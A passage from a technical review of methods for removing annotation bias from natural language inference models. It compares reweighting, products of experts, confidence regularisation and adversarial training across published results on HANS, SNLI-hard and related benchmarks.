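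This freedom creates a loophole. The main model can set g near 0 everywhere and learn the bias itself, which puts it back in ordinary training. On the reading-comprehension test with distracting sentences, g averaged only 0.13 and the F1 score was 42.3, against 42.5 without any debiasing. Clark and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a penalty to the loss:

R = λ × H(softmax(g(x) × log p_b))

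H is entropy, −Σ z log z, which is highest when the probabilities are uniform. A small g flattens the biased model's contribution and so raises the penalty. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8.

Such a high g would be dangerous with a confident biased model, because it raises a probability of 60% to 99% when the other two are 20% each. The reading-comprehension model gave every word in a sentence the same score, so sharpening its predictions somewhat was acceptable. The best penalty strength ranged from 0.005 on one synthetic dataset to 2.0 on this one. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that they chose it using the test sets, so results with the penalty are close to a best case.

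### Softening the target

These losses all weaken the signal from examples that the biased model solves. Clark and colleagues noted that it would be better to make the main model solve those examples by other means. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tried to get closer to this goal with confidence regularisation, which keeps every example at full weight but trains the main model to be less confident on examples that look biased.

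They first train a teacher, a copy of BERT-base, on the NLI data in the ordinary way. For each training example, the teacher outputs a probability t(k) for every label k, and the biased model outputs β = p_b(y). They then flatten the teacher's probabilities:

s(k) = t(k)^(1 − β) / Σ_j t(j)^(1 − β)

The teacher's probabilities stay the same if β is 0 and approach one third each as β approaches 1. Finally, a fresh BERT-base learns to reproduce s. Training a model on another model's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation if the two models have the same architecture. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes that this method is hard to run end to end because it needs a trained teacher, whereas a product of experts or focal loss can train the biased and main models together.

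With the same biased model as before, suppose the teacher gives the correct label 98% and each of the others 1%. If the label is contradiction, β is 0.90 and the target becomes 44%, 28% and 28%. If the label is entailment, β is 0.05 and the target stays at 97.5% for entailment. For a uniform main model, the gradient on the correct logit is −0.11 in the first case and −0.64 in the second. The biased example therefore has about as weak an effect as in a product of experts. Training ends at a different point, though, because the main model is no longer rewarded for certainty about biased examples. Given only the clue, it would settle at roughly 40% for contradiction and 30% for each other label, so a little of the bias survives.

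The method has no strength parameter to tune, which is an advantage when the test set has no matching development data. It also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MultiNLI's matched half from 9.0 points to 5.4, compared with 7.7 for a product of experts.

Part of the gain comes from self-distillation itself, though, not from correcting for bias. When Utama and colleagues ran self-distillation without the flattening step, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Weighting each example by the flattened probability of its correct label, without distillation, gave 65.3%, and the full method reached 69.1%.

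### Results on HANS

All the models below are BERT-base, trained on MultiNLI with a biased model that uses word-overlap features. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. MultiNLI accuracy is for the matched half of the development set, except for Utama and colleagues' figures, which are for the matched half of the test set and come from a single median run.

| Source | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
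|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 8 runs | Ordinary training | 84.2% | 62.4% ± 2.4 |
| | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% ± 3.5 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% ± 3.7 |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% ± 3.0 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty, tuned on HANS | 84.0% | 66.2% ± 2.6 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 4 runs | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.9% ± 1.9 |
| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% ± 0.6 |
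| | Focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% ± 0.2 |
| | Focal loss, γ = 3, tuned on HANS | 82.8% | 72.0% ± 1.4 |
| Utama and colleagues, 5 runs | Ordinary training | 84.6% | 61.1% ± 1.1 |
| | Learned-mixin | slightly lower | 64.9% ± 2.4 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% ± 2.6 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 69.1% ± 1.2 |

Every method improves on ordinary training, and in three separate implementations the product of experts gains between 4 and 8 points. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, single runs of the product ranged from 60.6% to 71.5%, and single runs of ordinary training from 58.0% to 66.0%, so a comparison of one run of each could easily have put ordinary training ahead. Clark and colleagues suspected that the ensembles made BERT's existing instability worse. Plain reweighting does as well as the more sophisticated methods,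 although it was the weakest debiasing method on the synthetic data.

The average hides a large change in behaviour. Clark and colleagues also gave accuracy separately for each type of HANS pair, and averaging over the three types gives:

| Method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 26% |
| Reweighting | 78% | 61% |
| Product of experts | 65% | 71% |
| Learned-mixin | 98% | 30% |
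| Learned-mixin with penalty | 96% | 36% |

A BERT model trained in a product of experts gets about a third of the entailed pairs wrong, while an ordinary one gets almost none wrong. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from predicting entailment less often. Doing so regardless of the sentences can't explain the whole gain, because a model that ignored them would average 50%. But ordinary BERT already averages 62%, so it must distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent, and raising its threshold for entailment might improve the average without any better understanding of syntax.

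He and colleagues reported bigger changes, measured in F1, which combines precision and recall. For non-entailed pairs with lexical overlap, BERT's F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 with a biased model built on hand-made overlap features, and to 79.8 with a hypothesis-only biased model. The second result is odd, because a hypothesis-only model cannot detect overlap, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no gain on HANS from the same kind of biased model. He and colleagues did not report the spread across runs. An F1 of 7.8 implies that their ordinary BERT labelled only about 4% of these pairs correctly, whereas Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT averaged 49%. An unusually bad starting point could account for much of the improvement.

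The same paper included stress tests that append irrelevant phrases such as "and false is not true" to sentences, which adds negation without changing the answer. Debiasing helped much less on these tests. BERT's F1 on entailment was 2.4 with ordinary training and between 4.3 and 17.9 with DRiFt, depending on the biased model. He et al. suggest that the added phrases also disturb the model in other ways. That seems right, but methods meant to reduce reliance on words like "not" still failed on negation.

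### Results on the hard subsets

The usual test for reliance on clues in the hypothesis is SNLI-hard or a subset of MultiNLI made in the same way. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both InferSent and BERT with a hypothesis-only biased model. Each cell gives accuracy on the full set, then on the hard subset. The MultiNLI figures are for the mismatched development set.

| Data and main model | Ordinary training | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Product of experts |
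|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, InferSent | 84.2% / 68.9% | 73.5% / 73.1% | 80.4% / 73.7% |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5% / 80.5% | 89.6% / 83.0% | 90.1% / 82.2% |
| MultiNLI, InferSent | 70.0% / 56.5% | 61.1% / 59.1% | 65.9% / 59.1% |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 84.5% / 77.6% | 84.9% / 78.9% | 84.9% / 79.2% |

InferSent trained with focal loss on SNLI gained 4 points on SNLI-hard, the hard third of the test set, but lost almost 11 points on the full test set. Its accuracy on the remaining easy items must therefore have dropped from about 92% to about 74%. This drop would be expected if focal loss had trained the model to discount the clues even where they were right, which helps on SNLI-hard. BERT gained only 1 to 3 points on SNLI-hard, but its overall accuracy fell far less.

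Utama and colleagues repeated the MultiNLI comparison with BERT. Their first figure is the average of five runs on the mismatched development set, and their second is from the median run on the hard part of the mismatched test set.

| Method | Mismatched | Mismatched, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% ± 0.1 | 75.9% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 81.2% ± 0.4 | 78.2% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% ± 0.2 | 78.7% |
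| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% ± 0.2 | 77.3% |

Confidence regularisation was the only method that did not lower the score on the full set, but it also improved least on the hard subset, although it had matched the product of experts on HANS. The learned-mixin did worse than the product of experts on both the full set and the hard subset, probably in part because Utama and colleagues had no suitable development data and used the default strength for its penalty.

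Debiasing can also reduce both kinds of bias at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of two biased models, one hypothesis-only and one based on overlap. BERT then scored 78.6% on the hard MultiNLI subset and 68.0% on HANS, compared with 77.6% and 61.9% for ordinary training. For focal loss, they averaged the two biased models' predictions before computing each example's weight, and BERT scored 78.4% and 69.1%. On the full mismatched set, both debiased models stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training. This is good evidence that reducing one bias need not prevent reducing the other, although someone still has to identify both biases first.

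### Why in-distribution accuracy falls

A model that ignores the clues inevitably loses some accuracy on in-distribution test data, where the clues help predict the label. He and colleagues also attribute the loss to an effectively smaller dataset, since examples that the biased model solves contribute almost nothing to training.

Utama and colleagues found that a product-of-experts model trained with overlap features lost accuracy largely on the examples the biased model could solve. When they put the biased model back into the product at test time, MultiNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the gain on HANS disappeared. The main model had relied on the biased model for those examples and had not learned another way to solve them.

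How much accuracy a model loses also depends on what it can learn beyond the biased model. He et al. tried a biased model that added up the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, so it had learned much more than annotation clues. BERT trained against it fell from 90.8% to 84.7%. Decomposable Attention, an older model that also ignores word order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6% because it had little left to learn.

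Deleting the solved examples works much worse than down-weighting them. When He and colleagues dropped every MultiNLI example that their hypothesis-only model got right, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 65.5%. Dropping the examples solved by overlap features lowered it to 51.7%, and the model then failed on the entailed pairs in HANS, with F1 scores of 10 or less. The biased model was wrong on every remaining example, so the training data now contained the reverse bias. A product of experts with the same features scored 81.7% on MultiNLI.

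These methods all need some training examples that go against the bias. He et al. tested this by adding a label's name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varying how often that label was correct. When it was correct in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test data where the added label was random, while DRiFt models lost at most about 5. If the added label were always correct in training, DRiFt would not help, because the gradient is zero when the biased model predicts every training label perfectly.

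Quora Question Pairs comes uncomfortably close to that limit. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone solve almost 80% of its training examples, and that the biased model gives the correct answer a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them, against 12% in MultiNLI. They tested the trained models on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning:

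| Method | Quora, duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularisation does lower in-distribution accuracy here, though by less than the other methods, largely because it changes the model's behaviour less. So its result on MultiNLI, where it gained 8 points on HANS without losing in-distribution accuracy, probably depends on that dataset having plenty of unbiased examples. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of PAWS a great deal, to 77.1% with confidence regularisation and 71.6% with ordinary BERT.

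### Two small replications from 2026

Two recent student-scale experiments tested this kind of debiasing on SNLI with ELECTRA-small. Their results conflict, and neither provides much evidence about the original methods.

Mathew reports 89.10% accuracy after debiasing, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Phan (2026), in *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, reports that errors on the 9,842 development examples rose from 1,015 to 1,074 in the best of three debiased models. The number of contradictions mistaken for neutral rose from 231 to 240, and the number of neutral examples mistaken for contradictions rose from 207 to 234.

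Both papers lower an example's loss weight as the biased model's confidence, c, rises, where c is its highest probability for any label. They call this a product of experts, although neither multiplies the two models' probabilities. Mathew's weight is 1 / c^1.5, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, and Phan's is 1 − αc, with α set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Neither weight depends on whether the biased model is right. In the worked example above, c is 0.90 whether the label is contradiction or entailment, so both examples get the same weight. The clue still appears with contradiction nine times out of ten, so it remains as useful to the main model as before. Clark and colleagues' reweighting avoids this by using the biased model's probability for the correct label, which keeps the counterexamples at nearly full weight.

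The numbers raise further doubts. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.80% in another. The higher figure cannot be right if all the results come from the same test set, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the paper reports. At 45.80%, the biased model is far weaker than the 2018 fastText classifier, which reached 67%. It has missed most of the bias, so lower agreement with it is weak evidence of debiasing. Even a perfect NLI model would agree with it 45.80% of the time. The paper also describes weights of about 0.3 for biased examples and 2.8 for unbiased ones, a ratio of nine, but with three labels its formula allows a ratio of at most 5.2. It describes its comparison of debiasing strengths as simulated.

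Phan's hypothesis-only model has the opposite problem. It scores 89.40%, almost the same as the 89.69% of the model given both sentences, while other hypothesis-only classifiers score between about 62% and 72% on SNLI. The two models also make nearly the same number of each kind of error, so the hypothesis-only model most likely received the premises by mistake. Phan concludes that a hypothesis-only model's confidence reflects both shortcuts and legitimate evidence. He et al. (2019) had good reasons for the same view, but Phan's results can't confirm it because the biased model may have received the premises. Phan also tested only on SNLI, where even successful debiasing usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

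## Training an encoder against one adversary or several

Reweighting and products of experts change how much the main model learns from each example, but they don't limit what its encoder stores about a hypothesis. Adversarial training is meant to limit this, because a classifier that reads the hypothesis vector can't exploit clues to the label that the vector doesn't contain.

### Gradient reversal

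The NLI classifier reads both sentence vectors, and the adversary reads only the hypothesis vector. At each training step, the two classifiers adjust their parameters to lower their own losses, L_NLI and L_adv, while the encoder adjusts its parameters to lower L_NLI and raise L_adv. If θ_e, θ_c and θ_a are the parameters of the encoder, the NLI classifier and the adversary, and μ is the learning rate, the updates are:

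θ_e ← θ_e − μ × (∂L_NLI/∂θ_e − λ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_e)

θ_c ← θ_c − μ × ∂L_NLI/∂θ_c

θ_a ← θ_a − μ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_a

This setup differs from training one encoder on two tasks only in the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to represent the clues more clearly.

Standard training software lowers one loss for the whole network, so it can't carry out these updates directly. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer copies the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. They designed it for image classifiers that learn from labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic ones, but must work on unlabelled images of another kind. Their adversary predicted which kind an image was, and the reversed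 gradient trained the encoder to produce similar features for both kinds.

That adversary predicted something separate from the main task. In NLI, the adversary and the NLI classifier predict the same label, but the adversary has no access to the premise. In principle, the encoder can help the classifier without helping the adversary. The vector for "The dog is sleeping" can record that a dog is asleep, which doesn't help predict the label without a premise to compare it with. But in SNLI, the word "sleeping" is itself a clue to contradiction. To defeat the adversary completely, the encoder would have to remove the information that the dog is asleep, which the NLI classifier needs.

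### One adversary, or randomly swapped premises

Belinkov and colleagues trained an InferSent model with a bidirectional encoder and fixed, pretrained word vectors. They controlled the adversary with two weights. The first, λ_Loss, multiplies the adversary's loss and so affects both the adversary and the encoder. The second, λ_Enc, multiplies only the reversed gradient that reaches the encoder. They tried six values of each weight, between 0.05 and 1.

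Their second method needs no extra classifier. In a fraction of the training pairs, they replaced the premise with one from a random example and kept the label. For example, "The dog is sleeping on the ground", which contradicts a premise about a dog running through the woods, might be paired with a premise about a man doing skateboard tricks and still be labeled a contradiction. Only clues in the hypothesis can reveal the original label, so on these pairs the researchers reversed the gradient to the hypothesis encoder and blocked it from the premise encoder. The NLI classifier still learns to predict the original label, so it also serves as the adversary.

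A reviewer of the paper pointed out a flaw in swapping in random premises. A neutral hypothesis may well be neutral to the random premise too, in which case training penalises a correct answer. The reviewer suggested swapping premises only in entailment and contradiction pairs.

The adversary lowered accuracy on SNLI's test set only slightly, from 84.22% to 83.56%, while training with swapped premises lowered it to 78.30%. Swapped premises also lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard from 68.02% to 55.60%. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain biases, and a reviewer suggested that the hypothesis vectors had lost information in general. The second explanation seems more likely, because a model that had stopped using the clues would lose accuracy mainly on the easy items. SNLI-hard is about a third of the test set, so accuracy on the remaining easy items must have fallen only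 from about 92% to about 90%.

To test whether the clues were gone, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its vectors. When the encoder had been trained against an adversary, the new classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, even though the adversary itself had done badly. When the encoder had been trained with swapped premises, the new classifier did worse as the weights grew, but NLI accuracy also dropped sharply.

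A new classifier also scored 63.26% on vectors from an encoder with random weights, compared with 34.28% for always choosing the most frequent label. Most of the bias therefore remains in the word vectors even when the encoder is untrained. Belinkov and colleagues had kept those word vectors fixed and suggested training them adversarially too in future work.

They also counted how often each model predicted contradiction for hypotheses with words such as "sleeping", "Nobody" and "empty". One version of the swapped-premise method reduced these predictions by 43% to 88%, depending on the word, while two other configurations had no consistent effect. The reduction is not clearly an improvement, because all 52 examples with "Nobody" were contradictions, and a model that predicts contradiction less often for them makes more mistakes.

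### Why the adversary's own score is misleading

The same problem had already appeared in work on privacy. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, as inferred from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network's vectors still held information about race after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50% and stayed there. When the adversary was at 49.0%, a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the frozen vectors, reached 56.0% on the same development tweets, compared with 64.5% when the network had been trained without an adversary. The new classifier reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training.

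Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder hid race only in the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers could also recover the protected attributes from held-out parts of the training data, so the encoder had not hidden them even there. The tweets whose authors' race stayed predictable contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg attribute this to rare words getting too few updates for the adversary to remove the information they carry about race. SNLI's bias may be hard to remove for the same reason, since its most predictive words are also fairly rare.

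An adversary can also fail because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose one number in the hypothesis vector is positive when the hypothesis contains a negation and negative when it does not, and the adversary has learned to predict contradiction when the number is positive. The encoder can make those predictions wrong by flipping the sign. The vector still shows whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and a new classifier can use that information by learning the opposite rule.

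To get around this, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and ensembles of adversaries that started from different random parameters. With five adversaries, race was recoverable with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for one, but with two or three it was slightly more recoverable than with one. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as bias and label are in NLI, the gap was wider:

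| Adversaries | Accuracy of a new classifier | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 67.9% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 71.5% |

With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task. This may be due more to the loss than to the number of adversaries. Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses, so ten adversaries push the encoder roughly ten times as hard as one. Even with a single adversary, λ = 5 kept sentiment accuracy at 50%.

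### Up to 20 adversaries

Stacey and colleagues averaged the losses instead. For a training set of examples with label y, an NLI prediction ŷ and predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_n from n adversaries, their objective is:

min over θ_e, θ_c, max over θ_a: Σ [(1 − λ) × L(y, ŷ) − (λ/n) × Σ_i L(y, ŷ_i)]

Here L is cross-entropy loss and the outer sum runs over the training examples. The adversaries maximise the objective by lowering their own losses. The encoder minimises it by lowering the NLI classifier's loss and raising the adversaries' average loss. Dividing by n keeps the adversaries' combined weight the same however many there are.

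The experiments used an InferSent model with a one-directional recurrent encoder, trained on SNLI. Stacey and colleagues varied the size of the sentence vector from 256 to 2,048 dimensions and the number of adversaries from 1 to 20, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 0.999. For the relearning test, they froze each encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on its hypothesis vectors and reported the highest accuracy among them:

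| Adversaries | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

At 2,048 dimensions, the size Belinkov and colleagues used, one adversary removes very little bias. This confirms their result and suggests that it was partly due to the vector's size. At 256 dimensions, one adversary removes nearly as much bias as 20 do.

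Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison between one and five adversaries with ten random seeds each. They used two significance tests, bootstrapping and the Mann–Whitney test, and corrected the p-values for making four comparisons:

| Dimensions | Mean, 1 adversary | Mean, 5 adversaries | p, bootstrapping | p, Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42.4% | 41.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 49.8% | 45.8% | < 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
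| 1,024 | 58.9% | 52.6% | < 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 2,048 | 61.6% | 58.7% | 0.0105 | 0.0005 |

Five adversaries remove more bias than one adversary does from all but the smallest vectors, although the tested difference at 2,048 dimensions is only 2.9 points. The drop to 53% with 20 adversaries is more striking, but these tests did not cover it.

### Why several adversaries may remove more

At 2,048 dimensions with one adversary, Stacey and colleagues also trained a separate hypothesis-only classifier whose errors did not affect the encoder. This classifier scored 58% by the end of adversarial training, without the encoder being frozen. The encoder had learned to defeat its adversary, but its representations still contained clues that another classifier could use.

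A second adversary with different parameters blocks some of these workarounds. In the flipped-sign example, if the second adversary predicts contradiction from a negative number, flipping the sign helps one adversary as much as it hurts the other, so the encoder gains nothing. Elazar and Goldberg hoped more broadly that each adversary would focus on a different aspect of the vector.

This probably also explains why larger vectors need more adversaries. A linear classifier with three labels depends on at most two independent directions in the vector, because only the differences between its three scores matter. At any moment, one adversary therefore tests at most two directions, whether the vector has 256 dimensions or 2,048, and 20 adversaries test at most 40. A larger vector has more room to store the same clue in several places, but it doesn't seem to hold more bias to begin with, since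 relearned accuracy without an adversary is 65% or 66% at every size.

Nothing in the objective makes the adversaries differ. If the encoder were fixed, linear adversaries trained for long enough would all converge to the same predictions, because they would be solving the same problem, which has a single best solution. Any benefit from using several adversaries depends on their different initial weights and on the encoder changing during training.

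Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that this was not enough in their experiments on race and sentiment in tweets. Their adversaries tended to learn similar internal representations, and the ensemble behaved much like a single adversary. They added a penalty for overlap between those representations:

L_diff = λ_diff × Σ_{i≠j} ‖h_iᵀ h_j‖²

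Here h_i is the hidden representation of adversary i. The penalty is zero when every pair of these representations is orthogonal. They measured bias by the gap in true positive rates between the two groups of authors. The gap was 31.8 points with ordinary training, 13.0 with one adversary, 12.0 with a plain ensemble and 8.4 with the penalty. The standard deviations for one adversary and the plain ensemble were above 3 points, so the plain ensemble was not clearly better than one adversary. Going from three adversaries to five or eight added little.

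Their encoder was largely fixed, with only two trainable layers on top, so the finding may not hold for an encoder trained from scratch on SNLI. Nobody seems to have tried the penalty on NLI, though it would be an obvious addition to Stacey and colleagues' method.

### How much of the bias is gone

With 2,048-dimensional encoders, training against 20 adversaries lowers relearned accuracy from 66% to 53%, which removes about two-fifths of the advantage over the 34% baseline. With 256 dimensions, training against five adversaries removes about three-quarters of the advantage. Relearned accuracy stays above the baseline for every encoder.

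These figures also count only what a linear classifier can find. Stacey and colleagues repeated the test with a non-linear classifier, a network of three linear layers with tanh functions between them. They used it as the adversary, in the relearning test, or in both:

| Adversaries | Relearning classifier | 2,048 dimensions, 10 adversaries | 512 dimensions, 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 56% | 44% |
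| Linear | Non-linear | 66% | 66% |
| Non-linear | Linear | 61% | 55% |
| Non-linear | Non-linear | 62% | 60% |

When the encoder is trained against linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier still reaches 66%, the same score a linear classifier gets from an encoder trained with no adversary. The 512-dimensional vectors look much cleaner than the larger ones in the linear test, but the difference disappears in the non-linear test. Linear adversaries appear to have changed the form of the clues more than they removed them. Training against non-linear adversaries lowers the non-linear score to 60% or 62%, a much smaller reduction than in the headline figures.

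Stacey and colleagues argue that if a linear classifier cannot relearn the bias from the vectors, a model with such a classifier will not base its decisions on it. This is close to a property called linear guardedness, which *LEACE* (2023) defines formally. A vector linearly guards a label if no linear predictor of the label from that vector achieves a lower loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. It is a real guarantee, but it has limits:

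- It requires relearned accuracy to fall to the baseline. The lowest score in these experiments was 42%, so none of the encoders qualifies.
- It covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that linear guardedness does not make the vector and the label independent, so a non-linear classifier may still recover the label.
- It holds for the data used to establish it. The same paper notes that it does not automatically extend to unseen examples.

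Even a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can reveal the guarded information through its predictions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) found that this depends on the number of labels. A classifier that chooses between two labels can't reveal the information, under certain assumptions, but one that chooses among more than two, as an NLI classifier does, can reveal a great deal of it.

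The guarantee also may not apply to InferSent. Its NLI classifier, which Stacey and colleagues describe as a multi-layer perceptron, receives the two sentence vectors, their difference and their product. A test on the hypothesis vector alone does not cover clues that appear only in its product with the premise vector. A claim of removal should be tested with a relearning classifier at least as powerful as the classifier that will use the vectors.

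### Effects on the model's predictions

Relearned accuracy can overstate a model's reliance on bias, because bias that remains in a vector does no harm if the NLI classifier ignores it. In the tweet experiments, for example, a linear classifier could still recover the author's race from the hidden vectors with 84.5% accuracy after training with Han and colleagues' penalty, barely less than the 85.6% after ordinary training, although the gap in true positive rates had shrunk by almost three-quarters.

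For NLI, Stacey and colleagues compared ten ordinary models with ten trained against one adversary and ten trained against 20 adversaries. Compared with ordinary training, one adversary raised mean accuracy on SNLI-hard by 1.1 points (p = 0.07) and 20 raised it by 1.6 points (p = 0.015). Only the second gain is statistically significant. The two gains differ by half a point and neither test compares them directly, so these results do not show that 20 adversaries are better than one.

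The gain is also small next to what a product of experts achieved with the same kind of encoder. In a comparison by Stacey and colleagues, the product of experts gained 4.2 points on SNLI-hard but lost 3.9 on the full SNLI test set, while their ensemble of adversaries gained 1.7 points on SNLI-hard and 0.8 on the full set. One would not expect a model that has given up useful clues to improve on the full test set, so the adversaries may have partly acted as a general regulariser, reducing overfitting. Stacey and colleagues also used a one-directional encoder for the relearning tests and a bidirectional one for these comparisons and for their tests on other NLI datasets, so the evidence of bias removal and the evidence of better accuracy come from different models.

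*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gave the adversaries more guidance. The researchers first searched the training hypotheses for phrases of up to three words, allowing gaps between the words, that strongly predict a label. For example, SNLI hypotheses that contain "Nobody" followed by any two words and a full stop are labelled contradiction 99.8% of the time. They called a test example easy if all such phrases in its hypothesis predicted the correct label, and hard if they all predicted wrong ones.

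They then trained InferSent with gradient reversal and tried one, two and three adversaries, of which two worked best. In the guided version, the adversaries gave five times the normal weight to training examples with a predictive phrase, and the NLI classifier gave five times the normal weight to examples without one. Each cell below shows accuracy on the full set, the easy examples and the hard ones:

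| Training | SNLI | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% / 97.2% / 58.9% | 70.4% / 92.7% / 54.4% |
| Guidance without adversaries | 84.1% / 95.5% / 61.7% | 70.1% / 92.1% / 54.9% |
| Adversaries without guidance | 81.6% / 92.5% / 59.9% | 68.8% / 91.1% / 54.7% |
| Adversaries with guidance | 82.2% / 86.9% / 63.3% | 68.0% / 87.9% / 55.3% |
| The same, with weights adjusted during training | 80.9% / 78.2% / 67.3% | 66.5% / 79.4% / 58.8% |

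On SNLI, adversaries alone gain 1 point on the hard examples but lose almost 3 on the full set, while guidance alone gains 2.8 points on the hard examples and loses 0.4 on the full set. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversaries disturb the encoder on sentences that contain no bias. Combining the two works better on the hard examples than using either alone, though most of the improvement comes from knowing which phrases are biased.

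The method in the last row looks best on the hard examples, but it was optimized directly for the measure that the table reports. During training, it adjusted the weights according to the gap between easy and hard accuracy on development data. On SNLI, it gained 8.4 points on the hard examples but lost 19 on the easy ones. Some of that gain may come from treating the phrases as evidence against their usual label.

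### Transformer encoders

All these NLI experiments used recurrent encoders that encoded the two sentences separately. BERT and RoBERTa normally process the premise and hypothesis together, so their vectors mix information from both, and there is no separate hypothesis vector to give to an adversary. Liu and colleagues expected such models to be harder to debias and left them for later work. No later experiment appears to have trained a BERT-type NLI encoder against several adversaries, so it is unclear whether such an encoder would need more than 20.

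The closest evidence is from Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), who used a single adversary with a different target. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, they trained RoBERTa to decide whether a MultiNLI hypothesis contradicts its premise. They trained the adversary to predict whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They did not need a separate hypothesis vector because a negation is easy to identify.

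The researchers measured a model's reliance on negation by its accuracy on examples where negation misleads, such as contradictions without a negation. If Acc is the model's accuracy on those examples and Acc* is that of a model trained on data where negation does not vary, the score is |1 − Acc / Acc*|. A score of zero means the model does as well as one that never had the clue. Adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training, whatever the correlation between negation and contradiction, but left it well above zero, even after the researchers had tuned the adversary's strength for the best removal. When adversarial training started from a model that did not rely on negation, the model began to rely on it.

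Kumar and colleagues explain the failure using a simplified case with one task feature and one negation feature. Suppose negation and contradiction agree in 80% of the examples. An adversary can then predict negation with 80% accuracy from the task feature alone, so its accuracy should not fall to 50% even if the encoder has deleted the negation feature. An encoder that keeps a little of that feature can leave the adversary's accuracy unchanged while helping the main classifier separate the labels by a wider margin, so training may produce such an encoder. The proof assumes linear classifiers and a frozen encoder, but the RoBERTa experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to that case.

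Adding more adversaries wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. The clue would still be correlated with the label, so keeping it would still help the encoder predict the label.

### Choosing the strength, number and depth of adversaries

The values of λ in different papers are not directly comparable. In Stacey and colleagues' objective, λ = 0.5 gives the NLI loss and the average adversary loss equal weight, and λ = 0.9 gives the adversaries nine times as much weight as the NLI loss. In the more common form, where the NLI loss has a fixed weight of 1, that nine-to-one ratio requires λ = 9. Averaging the adversaries' losses is better because researchers can then change the number of adversaries without changing their total strength.

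Raising λ is not a substitute for adding adversaries. With one adversary at 2,048 dimensions, Stacey and colleagues saw a clear reduction in bias only when λ was 0.9 or above, where NLI accuracy fell sharply. With 20 adversaries, bias fell further across the whole range of λ, and NLI accuracy held up even at the highest values. Han and colleagues found that setting λ too high can even increase bias. It makes sense to test a wide range of λ values and record both NLI accuracy and relearned accuracy for each.

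Five adversaries are a reasonable starting point for vectors of up to 512 dimensions, since adding more improved the result by at most 1 point. At 1,024 dimensions, ten adversaries did as well as 20. At 2,048 dimensions, the bias was still falling at 20 adversaries, so more might help. Where the task allows it, using a smaller sentence vector may be easier, because a single adversary at 256 dimensions worked better than 20 did at 2,048. However, this advice is based on linear relearning tests, and non-linear classifiers recovered just as much bias from the 512-dimensional vectors as from the larger ones.

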